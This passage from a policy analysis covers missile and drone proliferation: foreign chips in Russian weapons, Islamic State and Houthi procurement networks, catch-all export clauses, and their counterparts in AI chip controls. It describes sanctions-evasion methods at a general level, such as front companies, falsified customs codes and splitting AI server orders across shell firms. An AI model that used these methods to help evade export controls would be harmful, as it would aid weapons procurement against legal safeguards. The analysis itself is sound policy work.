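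The second forecast held up fairly well. Alberque and Wright counted 23 states with cruise missiles in 2021, along with one armed group, up from three in 1987. Their definition must be narrower than the one behind GAO's count of 70, most likely because it leaves out most anti-ship missiles. If so, the number was near the top of the forecast range six years after the forecast date. Their total does not separate out countries of concern, so it cannot be used to test the prediction for 2005.

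Not all of that growth is leakage. Some of the 23 belong to the regime, whose members are allowed to trade missiles among themselves. Taiwan and South Korea, often cited as successes for missile controls, gave up ballistic missile projects and then built advanced cruise missiles, as Sidhu points out. Controls on ballistic missiles may have pushed them towards cruise missiles, which were easier to make, though both also had dangerous neighbours and would have wanted some kind of missile anyway.

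### Western electronics in Russian weapons

Ukrainian investigators take apart the wreckage of the missiles and drones that Russia fires at Ukraine. HUR, Ukraine's military intelligence service, publishes what they find on a website called War and Sanctions, which DW describes as a detailed list of all the foreign components found so far. By early August 2026 the list had reached 5,816 foreign-made parts in 202 weapon systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components in over 200 Russian*. UNITED24 Media reported 177 systems in September 2025, so the total has grown partly because investigators had more wreckage to examine.

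In November 2026 Ukraine's foreign minister released counts for single weapons, which h.ua's *Сибіга* (2026) reported:

| Weapon | Foreign parts found |
|---|---|
| Iskander-M ballistic missile | more than 147 |
| 48N6 missile, fired from the S-400 air-defence system | more than 115 |
| Geran-5 jet drone | more than 115 |
| Geran-4 drone | more than 46 |

Other figures are higher. Ukrinform's *Russian Kh-101 missile may contain up to 250 parts of Western production* quotes a Ukrainian security official who put the maximum at 250 for that cruise missile and 400 for an attack drone, but said the numbers vary widely between production series. President of Ukraine's *Over 100,000 Foreign-Made Components Found in the Drones and Missiles* (2025) reports more than 100,000 parts in 549 weapons from one night in October 2025, or about 180 each.

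American companies are the largest source of foreign parts in Russian precision weapons. Euromaidan Press' *62 of the 140 foreign parts in this Russian missile were American* puts their share at 72%, though it was only 44% in the missile of its title. The named makers include Texas Instruments, Analog Devices, Microchip Technology and Nvidia, as well as Germany's Infineon and Japan's TDK. HUR found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer for running AI programs, in the wreckage of a new cruise missile. A "foreign" part here usually means one with a foreign company's name on it, wherever it was made.

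Most of these parts reach Russia through middlemen. An investigation cited by TechRadar found nearly 800,000 shipments of restricted goods between 2022 and 2024, worth close to $4 billion, and the main routes run through Hong Kong, mainland China and Turkey. *US tech found in Russian ballistic missiles* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that when governments sanction one intermediary, another replaces it almost as quickly. Russia is not simply using up old stock, since Ukrinform's *New foreign components have again been found in Russian drones* reports that investigators have found Western parts made in 2025. Russian arms plants also depend on imported equipment. *Ukrainian intelligence says Russia’s missile makers use gear from seven countries* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that HUR listed 30 foreign-made items at these plants in October 2026, 17 of them made outside China.

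No sensible control could cover some of the parts. УНН's *Европейские компоненты в российском оружии* (2026) describes Russian drones that carried mobile-phone SIM cards activated in Lithuania in 2024.

There is some evidence that pressure works. Ukrainska Pravda's *New foreign-made components discovered in Russian drones* (2026) reports that Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said in May 2026 that newer Russian drones contained virtually no Dutch parts, and that he credited cooperation with partner governments. Ukraine has also given partner countries hundreds of serial numbers so that they can trace where parts were sold (President of Ukraine, *Ukraine Has Provided Partner Countries with Hundreds of Serial Numbers*, 2026). But losing one country's parts does not hurt Russia much if it can buy equivalents from another. Ukrainian officials say Russia now makes more than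 100 ballistic and high-speed missiles a month and planned about 11,000 strike drones for August 2026.

All these counts come from a government at war that wants tighter sanctions. The wreckage is real and the chips carry their makers' names, but the number of parts in a missile does not show how many of them Russia could replace, or how many more missiles it would have built with free access to Western suppliers.

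Russia is also an odd case to cite as evidence that the MTCR leaked. It has been a member since 1995 and inherited its missile industry from the Soviet Union, so nobody expected the regime to stop it building missiles. It is evading the export bans that the United States, the European Union and Britain imposed after the invasion of 2022 and later supplemented with lists of priority goods. Many of the chips were ordinary products that anyone could buy before the invasion. Shipping them to Russia has generally been illegal since then, and they now reach it through third countries.

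### Four causes

The spread of missiles has at least four causes, and unlisted commercial parts account for less of it than the other three.

Most countries that own missiles bought them whole. Mahnken counts nearly 70 states with anti-ship cruise missiles and 19 that produce them, so about fifty must have got theirs from others. Non-members did much of the selling. The Soviet Union had supplied Scuds so widely that the MTCR's negotiators gave up on stopping them before the regime began, when about a dozen countries had them. China sold Saudi Arabia missiles with a range of 2,700 km in 1988, and North Korea sold Scuds to Iran and Syria. Members also sold freely, mainly anti-ship missiles too small for the regime's strictest rules. France's Exocet alone was in service in more than 29 countries by 2004. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Nonproliferation and Missile Defense* concluded from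 the regime's success with Western exporters that stricter enforcement among members would mainly raise the profits of suppliers outside it.

**Help from another state** explains most of the hardest ballistic missile cases. North Korea helped Egypt and supplied medium-range Nodong missiles to Iran and Pakistan, while Chinese firms kept sending missile technology to several countries after Beijing had promised to stop. North Korea itself had help. In 2010 it displayed a missile apparently derived from a Soviet submarine-launched one, which Karp takes as a sign that its programme relied far more on Russian technology than analysts had believed. Russia has also received help, since its Geran drones began as copies of Iran's Shahed.

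A country's own engineers matter in every missile programme, but they alone rarely explain its success. Mahnken thought that developing a cruise missile at home was the slowest way to get one and was unlikely to produce a modern missile. India is the strongest example of success through domestic engineering, although it too sought foreign rocket engines. Experts disagree about Iran. Karp cites the Israeli analyst Uzi Rubin, who argues that Iranian industry has passed the point where export controls could stop it and that imports now only speed it up. Others believe that Iran still depends on foreign parts. In diplomatic cables, American officials alleged that Chinese-made rocket components were reaching Iran through North Korea as late as 2010.

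Unlisted commercial parts explain little of the spread of ballistic missiles. Iraq is the one important exception. Before 1991 it bought dual-use goods from the United States that were not on the MTCR's list, and the Commerce Department had no legal power to stop exports of unlisted items on missile grounds. Bowen regards this as proof that no list could cover everything a missile maker might use. Commercial parts contributed much more to cruise missiles and drones, and today they help Russia produce both in large numbers. Even there, they mostly improve weapons designed elsewhere or help to make more of them. Armed groups such as the Houthis and Islamic State have relied on commercial parts more heavily than most governments have.

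### Successes that leave no evidence

Defenders of the regime argue that a survey of existing missiles understates what the controls achieved. It shows where controls failed, but it cannot count missiles that were never built or programmes that governments never started because they could not get the parts.

Counting the programmes that governments began and then abandoned avoids part of the problem, which is why Karp's dozen would-be makers of intercontinental missiles and Spector's nine successes carry some weight. Sceptics answer that those governments would have stopped anyway. Sidhu notes that Argentina, Brazil, Libya and South Africa all went through political changes at home while their regions became safer, and that Egypt was receiving about $2 billion a year in American aid. Isby's *Barriers to Proliferation And Pathways to Transfer*, a paper for a US commission on the missile threat,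 credits both internal politics and international pressure. Spector largely accepts the sceptics' point. He says outside events helped in virtually every case, and that the regime gave diplomats a standard to use when they did. Karp objects to calling these the easy cases, because every success took concerted effort and bringing countries into the regime often meant adapting its standards so that they could keep smaller missiles or civilian space launchers.

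The missing evidence could also count against the controls. India officially justified its missile programme partly by the need to make parts at home in case foreign embargoes cut them off. Sidhu thinks the regime strengthened waning domestic support for several such programmes. If he is right, some programmes that survived would have ended without the regime.

Ballistic and cruise missiles faced the same regime over the same years, as the Cold War ended, so comparing them gives a rough test of why ballistic programmes were abandoned. If calmer politics had been the whole explanation, interest in cruise missiles should have fallen too, but it rose. That suggests that the difficulty of getting specialised parts also contributed. The comparison is imperfect, since cruise missiles also became more attractive after their use in the 1991 Gulf War, and the regime's leading members went on using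 and selling them. Demand for ballistic missiles was also weakening for other reasons. North Korea's missile exports have dropped sharply since the early 1990s, and the analyst Joshua Pollack, whom Karp cites, attributes this more to a shortage of buyers than to export controls.

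## Armed groups that built missiles and drones from commercial parts

Islamic State and the Houthis both made weapons out of commercial parts, but only the Houthis had a government helping them. Islamic State, the jihadist group that held large parts of Iraq and Syria from 2014, ended up mainly with small drones that dropped small bombs at short range. The Houthis, who control north-western Yemen and have Iran's support, have hit targets about 2,000 km away with missiles and 2,600 km away with drones. The contrast gives a rough idea of how far an armed group can get with commercial parts alone.

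### Islamic State's buyers

Many of Islamic State's drones were quadcopters of the kind photographers buy. In the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul in 2016 and 2017, its fighters used them to drop munitions on government troops. A quadcopter flies only a few kilometres, far short of the missile regime's 300 km threshold, so a shop could sell one without thinking about missile controls. But few suppliers would knowingly sell to the group.

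Conflict Armament Research, a British organisation that traces weapons found in war zones, spent 18 months mapping the people and money behind purchases for the group's weapons workshops. The buyers hid behind front companies, corresponded under false names and had other people place orders. American officials linked some of the drone purchases to Siful Haque Sujan, a Bangladeshi computer engineer who had studied in Britain and run a business in Cardiff. An American air strike killed him near Raqqa, Syria, in December 2015. Most of the group's quadcopter bombing came later, so its drone supply can't have depended on him alone.

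Nobody has a reliable total for what the group bought. Investigators who work from captured goods and business records can trace the networks that left records but learn much less about what the group's agents bought locally for cash.

Governments' arms industries use the same kinds of parts. Conflict Armament Research examined the remains of Turkish-made missiles from 17 air strikes in north-east Syria in 2021 and 2022. The electromagnetic brakes that helped steer the missiles came from a company in the European Union and had been declared for use in medical vehicles.

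### What investigators know about the Houthis' supplies

The Houthis seized Yemen's capital, Sana'a, in 2014, and the UN Security Council has had an arms embargo on them since 2015. At the time their most advanced weapons were anti-tank missiles. They then used up the Scud missiles they had captured from the Yemeni army, probably by mid-2017, and turned to Iranian designs. According to Cyprus Mail's *How Yemen's Houthis went from a small mountain militia* (2026), a rapid advance in September 2026 gave them control of the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea.

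The broadest evidence on the Houthis' supplies comes from the Century Foundation, an American think tank. Its researchers built a database of more than 370 items from almost 140 land and sea seizures of goods bound for the group. They also used about 150 interviews, port statistics, satellite images and ships' position signals.

The seizures in the database shifted from finished weapons to parts. Of the forty items that authorities seized between 2015 and 2018, fifteen were Iranian and two were Chinese. By 2020, about 35% of the recorded seizures were of components and raw materials, mostly for landmines. In 2024 and 2025, more than 80% of the seized items were for making weapons. From 2021 to 2025, 35% of the items originated in China and 21% in Iran.

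These percentages describe what the authorities caught, which may differ a lot from what got through. The Houthis have fired hundreds of ballistic missiles, but the authorities have captured only five motors for them during the war, all in one shipment in January 2024. The database also averages fewer than three items per seizure, so an "item" is presumably a type of goods. If so, a shipment of 1.5 million mine detonators could carry no more weight in the percentages than a few rifles.

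Some of the recent rise in detected parts probably reflects a change in where cargo was inspected. American and Israeli air strikes damaged the Houthi-held port of Hodeidah, and shippers sent their containers to government-held Aden, where customs officers could open them. In August 2025 officers there stopped one shipment of 44 containers. The UN's *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Yemen* (2025) attributes an increase in detections to this change of port. The move towards parts was already visible in 2020, so the change of port can't explain all of it.

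Conflict Armament Research's 2026 study, *Analysing Houthi Missile Components*, documents more than 800 missile and drone components from seizures in the Red Sea in 2024 and 2025. The Jerusalem Post, which quotes the study at length, reports that the 800 came from a single seizure in June 2025, when Yemeni forces loyal to the government stopped a dhow carrying some 750 tons of weapons and materials. If that is right, the study describes one large consignment in detail but covers very little of the rest of the trade.

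The components came from at least a dozen weapon systems, including ten types of missile. They carried the brands of companies based in at least 16 countries and territories, including the United States, Germany, Japan, China and Iran. The investigators could link only 5% of them to Iranian production. As with the parts in Russian weapons, a brand doesn't prove where a part was made, and formal tracing has shown that some of the components in these weapons were counterfeit. Some of the electronics were less than two years old.

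The 5% figure means that Iran's weapons contain few Iranian-made parts, not that Iran supplied only 5% of the shipment. The parts carried codes showing which missile each one belonged to, and the codes used Iran's names for the missiles instead of the Houthis' names. Somebody in Iran's supply network had apparently bought foreign components, sorted them by weapon and sent them on as sets. The Century Foundation's 21% instead measures where the seized goods came from, shipment by shipment.

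The UN Panel's 2025 report might have settled some of these points, but it contains no detailed analysis of arms because the Panel's weapons expert started work only in October, after the Panel had submitted its findings. The Secretary-General had appointed the other four members from April. The Panel inspected seized goods in Yemen, but the Houthis did not let it into their territory, and it received no reply to 55 of its 87 official letters to governments, companies and other bodies. It concluded that governments were not implementing the sanctions effectively.

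The Security Council also asked the Panel for a report on dual-use components and precursor chemicals by April 2026, according to the United Nations. In November 2026 Khabar, a Yemeni news agency openly hostile to the Houthis, described a Panel report on that subject. The experts had compared Yemen's imports of chemicals and electronics in 2014 and 2024, and warned that a change in import patterns can point to a risk but does not prove that anyone used the goods for weapons. Customs codes often don't distinguish products by technical quality or possible military use, so a drone motor and a factory fan motor can look similar in the figures.

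### Four routes into Yemen

The Century Foundation's researchers verified four channels, and they think there are others.

The busiest smuggling route runs directly from Iran and brings the most important goods, including missiles and missile parts. Dhows carry the cargo to points off the Yemeni coast, where smaller boats collect it, and trucks then take it overland to Houthi territory. A second route runs through the Horn of Africa, above all Djibouti, where traders mix Iranian goods with chemicals and other supplies from China, India and African countries. The dhow that was stopped in June 2025 had sailed from there. According to the forces who stopped it, its crew said it had made the same voyage twelve times in 18 months, which would mean the authorities caught roughly one trip in thirteen.

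The third channel is ordinary container shipping, mainly from China, and it looks most like Islamic State's purchasing. In a 2023 case, a front company ordered drone parts from several Chinese manufacturers and shipped them to Aden as commercial electronics, in containers that also held legitimate goods. The cargo was listed on the shipping papers as "industrial equipment". In June 2024 the US Treasury sanctioned a Houthi procurement agent and his businesses in China.

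Goods also travel by road from ports in Oman and the United Arab Emirates, and officials believe that smaller items such as guidance systems take this route. The volume is uncertain because seizures there are rare and, according to Yemeni officials, neither country answers requests for help. An earlier UN report also described parts arriving overland from Oman. That report found that the Houthis bought critical components from companies in Europe and Asia through layers of intermediaries, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Experts Accuse Houthis of Violating Arms Embargo*.

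Many of these sales were legal when the manufacturer made them. Wolf-Christian Paes, who served on the UN Panel from 2018 to 2023, says in *The supply chains and gaps in export controls* (Gornall, 2026) that companies lawfully exported the components to China, and others then re-exported them and smuggled them into Yemen. The manufacturer has broken no rule unless it is liable under the knowledge standard.

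On 12 November 2026 the Security Council voted unanimously to renew its Yemen sanctions and to try to cut off the supply of dual-use components and chemicals (Kossaify, 2026, *UN Security Council unanimously agrees moves to halt Houthi drone and missile*). The Panel is to grow from four members to six (Xinhua, 2026, *UN Security Council reauthorizes Yemen sanctions*). The details of the component controls were still undecided and needed to be settled before January 2027 (Libnanews, 2026, *Yémen : sanctions reconduites, embargo à renforcer*).

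### Kits or open market

The Houthis rely on Iran more for some weapons than for others. They are most self-sufficient in landmines, which they make in enormous numbers from imported detonators and chemicals. One demining organisation alone has cleared about 460,000 mines, improvised bombs and unexploded munitions since 2015. The Houthis can also build a large share of some drones from imported components. An older Conflict Armament Research dispatch on Houthi drones similarly found that some parts were made locally and the more sophisticated electronics were bought abroad.

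The Houthis make the bodies, fuel and explosives for their missiles but depend on Iran for the designs, guidance systems, motors and fins, according to the Century Foundation. Its researchers asked an arms expert to compare the group's main missiles and aerial drones with Iran's, and the expert found an Iranian counterpart for every one. The expert relied largely on the weapons' appearance and on seized parts, but American defence intelligence analysts reached the same conclusion.

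The 2026 evidence supports this view of the missiles. Rob Hunter-Perkins, head of research at Conflict Armament Research, told AlTaher in *Houthis expand arsenal with drones and missiles from Iran* that the seized consignments were "DIY kits". He thought sending weapons as kits made them harder to detect and took a lot of planning. In its study, his organisation treats the Iranian labels as probable assembly guides. A buyer who had chosen the parts on the open market would not need labels in another country's terminology.

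Iran sent the Houthis instructors as well as hardware. Advisers from Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports, began working with the Houthis around 2006, and Houthi personnel have trained in Iran, Lebanon and Syria. Dawn reports that in 2024 UN experts attributed the Houthis' transformation to "unprecedented" outside military support, mainly from Iran and Hezbollah.

The 2026 war in Iran partly tested how far the Houthis could manage on their own. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, describes heavy bombardment of Bandar Abbas, the port where the smuggling route begins. On 27 March Yemeni government forces stopped a ship that had left there two weeks earlier, and found copper wire and medicines but, as far as is publicly known, no missile parts. The Stimson Center argues that local assembly needs imported components at every level. Yet the Houthis were still attacking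 Saudi Arabia in November. They may have been using up their stocks or receiving parts by other routes, and no evidence published so far shows which. Paes expects that cutting off Iran alone might not end the threat, because the group keeps expanding its own production.

On this evidence, parts from the open market were enough to build mines and short-range drones, and they greatly increased production of longer-range drones once somebody had supplied the design. Neither group has yet built a modern long-range missile this way. The Houthis got the hard parts of their missiles through Iran, which had itself got round export controls to buy most of the components abroad.

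### What assembly still took

Twelve years passed between Hezbollah's first regular contacts with the Houthis and 2018, when Houthi media first showed workshops making drone moulds and mortar shells. By 2025 the Houthis still could not make their most complex weapons.

They also needed workshops and machinery. The containers that officers opened at Aden in 2025 held drones and drone parts, along with precision lathes, robotic welding equipment and machines for making circuit boards. The Century Foundation's researchers measured the night-time light from six isolated sites that they think produce or store weapons. The light began to increase in 2020 and rose fastest between 2023 and 2025, when seizures of advanced components also increased. This is weak evidence by itself, since a better electricity supply could also make a site brighter, and the researchers claim only that it lends "some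 weight" to their other findings.

An armed group needs territory and money to run workshops. The UN Panel describes the Houthis levying taxes, seizing companies and controlling Yemen's telecommunications. Islamic State also governed cities while its drone programme was at its height. Both were closer to small governments than to hidden cells. In 2003 a New Zealander set out to build a cruise missile at home, but no lone enthusiast has gone on to build an arsenal.

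Finally, both groups could accept crude results. UN investigators first realised that the Houthis were assembling their own missiles, drones and mines because the workmanship was worse than Iran's. Poor workmanship mattered less to them than it would to an ordinary air force, because a weapon can fail often and still frighten shipping companies or people in a neighbouring capital, and a badly finished mine still stops people from crossing a field.

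### The AI equivalent of a kit

An armed group could not build a frontier AI system from commercial parts, as the Houthis built drones, because it would need thousands of scarce processors and a data centre it could not hide. Settling for a cruder model would not help much, because training with too little computing power would probably produce one worse than some that developers already give away.

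Such a group has little reason to try. Model weights help their user in roughly the way an Iranian kit helps the Houthis, because they contain the result of design work and machinery that somebody else paid for. The user still needs hardware to run the model, but far less than training it takes, and a single server is enough for many models. With an account at a company that runs the model, the user needs even less. This calls for the skills of Islamic State's buyers, who knew how to look like ordinary customers.

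The comparison fails on resupply. The Houthis must replace every missile they fire with another motor and another guidance set, and each shipment gives a navy or a customs officer another chance to stop it. A group that has copied a model's weights needs no second delivery, although it will fall behind as better models appear. A provider that sells access through an account can see how the customer uses it and can close it at any time, whereas a maker of drone motors has no such control over a motor it has already sold.

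The Yemeni and Syrian cases are a poorer guide to how much skill an AI user would need. Iran had to send trainers along with its missile parts, but a capable model can provide some of the training. Neither case shows how much that would help a group without engineers of its own.

Chip controls therefore work poorly against small groups. A limit that hampers a Chinese developer who needs tens of thousands of processors hardly affects a buyer who needs eight. For armed groups, the controls that matter are those on weights and accounts. BIS no longer requires a licence for weights, and its remote-access rule covers only significant rentals of computing power, which a small group running a finished model would not need.

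## Whether catch-all clauses stop unlisted parts

Iraq before 1991, Islamic State and the Houthis all bought parts that were not on any control list. Catch-all clauses, which restrict unlisted parts based on the buyer's purpose, are the main legal tool against such purchases. In missile controls, they have worked best when a government had already identified the buyer, and have done little to stop buyers nobody suspected. The AI rules have copied this approach.

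### From an American initiative to an international rule

The United States has had a catch-all clause for nuclear goods since the early 1980s, according to *“Catch All” Controls* (Nilsson, 2000). Nilsson, then an export policy analyst at the Commerce Department, gives two reasons for extending it. Washington took many goods off its lists as the Cold War ended, and the number of individual licences it processed fell from 175,000 in 1980 to under 13,000 in 1999. It also discovered that Iraq had been using unsophisticated dual-use goods to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons.

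President George H. W. Bush announced the extension, called the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, on 13 December 1990. He had vetoed an export bill the month before, and Wisconsin Project's *Tug of war over high-tech exports* says the initiative followed criticism of that veto. The White House (1990) also promised exporters a presumption of approval for licence applications. On the same day it approved, with safeguards, several long-delayed applications from a set covering high-performance computers for Brazil, India and China. In March 1991 the government issued regulations for exporters who "know or are informed" that they are helping a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programme. The White House (1991) also pressed allies to act, since "the United States cannot do the job alone".

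Most of them adopted catch-all clauses over the next decade. The Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology* (2001) dates the clauses of the European Union and Australia to 1995, Japan's to 1996, Argentina's to 1997 and Russia's to 1999.

Bolkcom and Squassoni (2002), in *Cruise Missile Proliferation*, say the MTCR adopted a catch-all clause in 1993, but that year's guidelines did not cover unlisted parts such as pumps or circuit boards. Under the U.S. government's *Guidelines for Sensitive Missile-Relevant Transfers* (1993), members presume denial for any listed item, and for any complete missile whether listed or not, if they have persuasive information that it is meant to deliver weapons of mass destruction. Members decided to add catch-all requirements for unlisted items at Buenos Aires in September 2003, sixteen years after the regime began, as MTCR's *Press Statement September 26,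 2003* (2003) records. GAO thought this change had a negligible practical effect because nearly all members already had such a law.

### What an exporter must know

Nilsson estimated that over 95% of American exports fall under the regulations but appear on no list. Following a single order shows how the missile clause works for such goods.

Suppose a company in Ohio sells small electric actuators, which move the control surfaces of model aircraft and could do the same on a drone. A trading firm in Oman, which the American missile clause covers, orders 400 of them. The company finds that the actuators are not on the control list. It still needs a licence if it knows that they are for long-range drones in Oman, or if BIS has warned it about the buyer. If it believes that the buyer supplies hobby shops, and nothing about the order suggests otherwise, it can ship, and the government may never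 hear of the sale.

BIS publishes "red flags", signs that a buyer may not be what it seems, and expects exporters to look into them before shipping. Nilsson gives the example of a small bakery that orders a high-performance computer. A trading firm with no customers in the model aircraft business would also raise a red flag.

If the company does apply, Commerce usually consults the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. They consider the buyer's record, the risk of diversion and how much the item would help a weapons programme. American firms and citizens, including banks and freight forwarders, also need a licence to knowingly help a missile programme in one of the listed countries, even if the parts aren't American.

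In fiscal year 2005, according to the Department of Commerce's *Missile Technology Controls* (2006), officials approved 101 applications under the catch-all clause, refused 35 and returned 176 without a decision. For listed missile goods, they approved 793, refused 5 and returned 31. They refused about one in nine applications under the clause and fewer than one in a hundred for listed goods.

This may overstate how well the clause finds bad sales, because a significant share of the returned applications concerned parts of India's space agency, whose dealings the government had already singled out by name. When Washington removed three of the agency's units from the Entity List, Commerce expected applications under the clause to fall significantly. Much of the time, then, officials were using the clause to check sales to buyers they already knew about.

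### The New Zealand missile

In May 2002 Bruce Simpson, a New Zealand blogger who built model aircraft and simple jet engines, published an article arguing that anyone could make a cruise missile from parts on open sale. The next year he set out to prove it by building one for US$5,000, buying most of the parts from eBay and other online shops. He said he wanted to draw attention to an existing threat so that governments would work on defences against it.

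GAO found that American companies had sold Simpson components legally and without government review. His parts were unlisted, and the catch-all clause then in force covered only 12 named missile projects and 20 countries, which did not include New Zealand. The clause also applied only to missiles that met the MTCR's range and payload thresholds. Simpson was not on any terrorist list either. Even a seller who knew his plans could therefore have shipped the parts without a licence.

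Commerce officials told GAO that they could not act under export law until he used the weapon improperly. One explained that the clause assumed terrorists would not try to acquire illicit arms in friendly countries.

New Zealand's tax authority prosecuted Simpson, who went bankrupt and put the project on hold. He said the prosecution was political. He later resumed work and says he finished a prototype, which is now somewhere in New Zealand at a location he does not know. He describes not knowing as a legal strategy to avoid prosecution while others test it.

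The strength of this case depends on whether such a missile would work, and Commerce gave two different answers. Its officials told GAO that someone could build a rudimentary cruise missile from unlisted parts. In March 2004, however, the department's Matthew Borman told a congressional hearing that its engineers were sceptical, according to Arms Control Association's *GAO Says Feds Lax in Countering Cruise Missile, UAV Threats* (2004). The engineers' doubts seem reasonable if the missile has to hit a distant target reliably, but GAO was concerned about terrorists, who might settle for much less.

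Commerce also objected to the word "gap". It said that once it learned of a dangerous buyer, it could require licences for further shipments or ask other countries to seize the goods. GAO replied that it was unclear how Commerce would learn of such a buyer, since exporters were not obliged to come forward.

### The 2004 amendment

GAO's draft report recommended requiring a licence for any item that an exporter knew, or had reason to know, was for a cruise missile or drone of any range. Commerce objected that such a broad rule would burden legitimate trade, much of it with allies, so GAO instead asked the department to review the clause. This led to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2004), which took effect on 8 November.

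The amendment dropped the list of named projects, which the Bureau of Industry and Security admitted had not identified every programme of concern. It also dropped the 500 kg payload test, so the clause covered any rocket or drone with a range of 300 km in the listed countries. A new provision applied worldwide to rockets and drones of any range, but only if they were for delivering chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Four months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2005) clarified that this provision covered designing, developing and producing these rockets and drones as well as using them.

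GAO marked its recommendation as implemented, citing the worldwide provision. Yet that provision would have covered Simpson's purchases only if a seller knew that he planned to deliver one of those three kinds of weapon. The amendment closed the gap for the most destructive weapons, but someone in New Zealand could still buy unlisted American parts without a licence to build a missile with an ordinary explosive warhead, the kind a private builder is most likely to manage. BIS's power to warn sellers would not help much either, because under the amended clause it extends only to the uses the clause forbids.

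### Why enforcement was hard

Sales that the clause covered were still hard to police. Customs officials told GAO that unlisted parts often resemble listed ones. Their inspectors are not engineers, and shipping papers do not name the product a component will go into, so inspectors often cannot tell what a part can do. Buyers who could not get advanced drones tried to buy model aircraft and their parts instead. The officials also said the government had to prove that an exporter knew the law and intended to break it.

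Commerce disputed that last point, saying that in a civil case it only had to meet the knowledge standard. That test is easier, but it still requires evidence of what somebody at the company knew. Commerce's reports for 2001 and 2006 both put the knowledge standard first among the difficulties of enforcement.

Technical thresholds were also a problem. Commerce did not pursue some investigations because the goods fell below the control limits, even though a buyer could later add components that raised them above those limits. Officials gave the example of software that an upgrade card would turn into a controlled item.

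By October 2003 customs investigators had completed only two cases involving drones, both about suspected diversion to Pakistan. One found no violation, and the other ended in a guilty plea and prison terms of 24 and 30 months for two defendants. The only intercepted shipment that officials could name was a propeller for a Predator drone bound for Afghanistan. Inspections abroad were also rare. Officials had found that the rules were easy to evade, so they probably did not catch most illegal sales, though the small number of cases could also mean that few such sales took place.

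In 2005 one industry commenter made the opposite complaint to Commerce, saying that the catch-all clauses were too broad and imposed substantial costs, and asked for limits by region and technical parameter. Such limits would have made the clauses more like an ordinary control list, which doesn't cover the unlisted parts the clauses were meant to catch.

### Customs codes for Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, governments wanted to keep ordinary chips, capacitors and connectors out of Russian weapons factories. A catch-all clause that depends on the seller's knowledge works badly for this, because a distributor that sells capacitors by the million cannot know where each one ends up. The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan therefore drew up a common list of about fifty types of goods that Russia needed for its weapons. They identified the goods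 by customs code, the number traders enter on a customs declaration.

For a direct shipment to Russia, the seller's knowledge of the military use no longer matters, because a listed customs code is enough to bring the shipment under control. For sales to other countries, governments treat the codes as a warning sign and ask sellers and banks to look harder at, say, a new company in Hong Kong that orders listed goods. Since March 2024 the European Union has also required many exporters to include a ban on re-export to Russia in their contracts. Officials can also track the codes in trade statistics, which they cannot do with a list defined by technical thresholds.

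The evidence that the lists worked is weak. The restricted shipments to Russia that investigators counted between 2022 and 2024 averaged about $5,000 each, and a sale of that size looks like ordinary trade. The best sign of success is that Dutch parts have nearly disappeared from newer drones, but as noted earlier, this may not have hurt Russia much.

The lists probably raised Russia's costs, since every extra middleman takes a margin, but these figures do not show by how much. The shipment count also starts before the common list existed, so it mixes the effect of the list with that of the earlier bans. Customs codes are also imprecise, because a single code can cover both the processor in a washing machine and one that could guide a missile, and a smuggler can enter a false code.

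### What the AI rules borrowed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied the catch-all idea to computing by controlling goods for supercomputers in China. BIS extended the control to the other arms-embargoed countries in October 2023. It defines a supercomputer as a system that can perform 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations a second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet, which corresponds to about 6,400 square feet of floor. Roughly 3,000 of Nvidia's H100s, its leading AI chip when the control was new, would reach that speed.

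Like the missile clause, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* requires a licence when an exporter has "knowledge" that an item is destined for a forbidden use. The supercomputer part covers a narrower range of goods than the missile clause. It applies only to certain categories of chips, computers and components, though these include ordinary chips that a Chinese buyer could otherwise get without a licence. A companion clause on advanced chip factories covers any item under American jurisdiction.

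The exporter also needs to know less under the supercomputer control than under the missile clause. It need only know that the goods are for a very large computer in a forbidden country, rather than something about a weapon. The computer's owner and purpose do not matter, so the control can cover a Chinese company training a commercial model, which the usual clauses that Brockmann describes would not.

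The definition suits scientific computing better than AI. Developers mostly train models with 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, so a chip designed for that work can be very useful for AI but score poorly on the 64-bit and 32-bit measures.

BIS also updated its warning signs in May 2025. It told sellers of AI chips to be wary of, among other things, customers with no record of buying such chips before October 2022 and data centres that cannot show they have the power and cooling to run them. These signs are a more detailed version of Nilsson's bakery test. BIS went further with chip factories, requiring them to presume that certain chips are controlled. The November 2026 rule treats some rentals of computing power as a forbidden use.

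### Whether AI suits a catch-all better

Catch-all clauses suit AI chips better than missile parts. A frontier developer needs tens of thousands of processors, and few companies sell them. Even the 3,000 processors in the example above would draw a few megawatts, so the buyer needs a building with a large electricity supply. The seller can ask for the address and the power contract and check the answers, while the Ohio company has no comparable questions to ask buyers of its actuators.

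Some of the obstacles GAO described are also smaller for AI servers. An inspector can learn to recognise one without an engineering degree, and there is no hobby market of similar-looking products in which to hide it.

These advantages depend on the buyer placing one large order under its own name. If thirty shell companies in several countries each order 96 processors, or twelve servers of the usual size, each order looks like one from a medium-sized business, and the seller may never see the building where the servers end up. A data centre in Malaysia could also pass every check on its power and cooling and later resell the servers.

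Large orders also make caution more expensive for sellers. Turning down a doubtful customer would cost the Ohio company a few thousand dollars but could cost a server maker tens of millions. If the server maker deliberately avoided asking questions, investigators would still have to prove it, which Commerce repeatedly reported was difficult in missile cases.

In December 2026 Huang accepted that smugglers were getting Nvidia's chips into China, which shows that warning signs and end-use rules have not stopped diversion, even of chips on the control list. How many sales these measures prevented is unknown. Commerce noted in its missile reports that exporters rarely pursue deals they expect officials to refuse, and a seller who turns down a suspicious order files no licence application.

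The missile figures for 2005 suggest that a catch-all clause would help most with known buyers. Officials can identify most large AI developers because there are so few, and BIS can add them to the Entity List. The clause is not much stronger for AI than it was for missiles when the buyer is a new shell company with plausible paperwork.

A catch-all clause should be most effective against a large machine that a well-known company builds openly in China, because suppliers under American jurisdiction would find it hard to claim they did not know about it. The company would then have to use smuggled chips or hardware that American rules do not cover.

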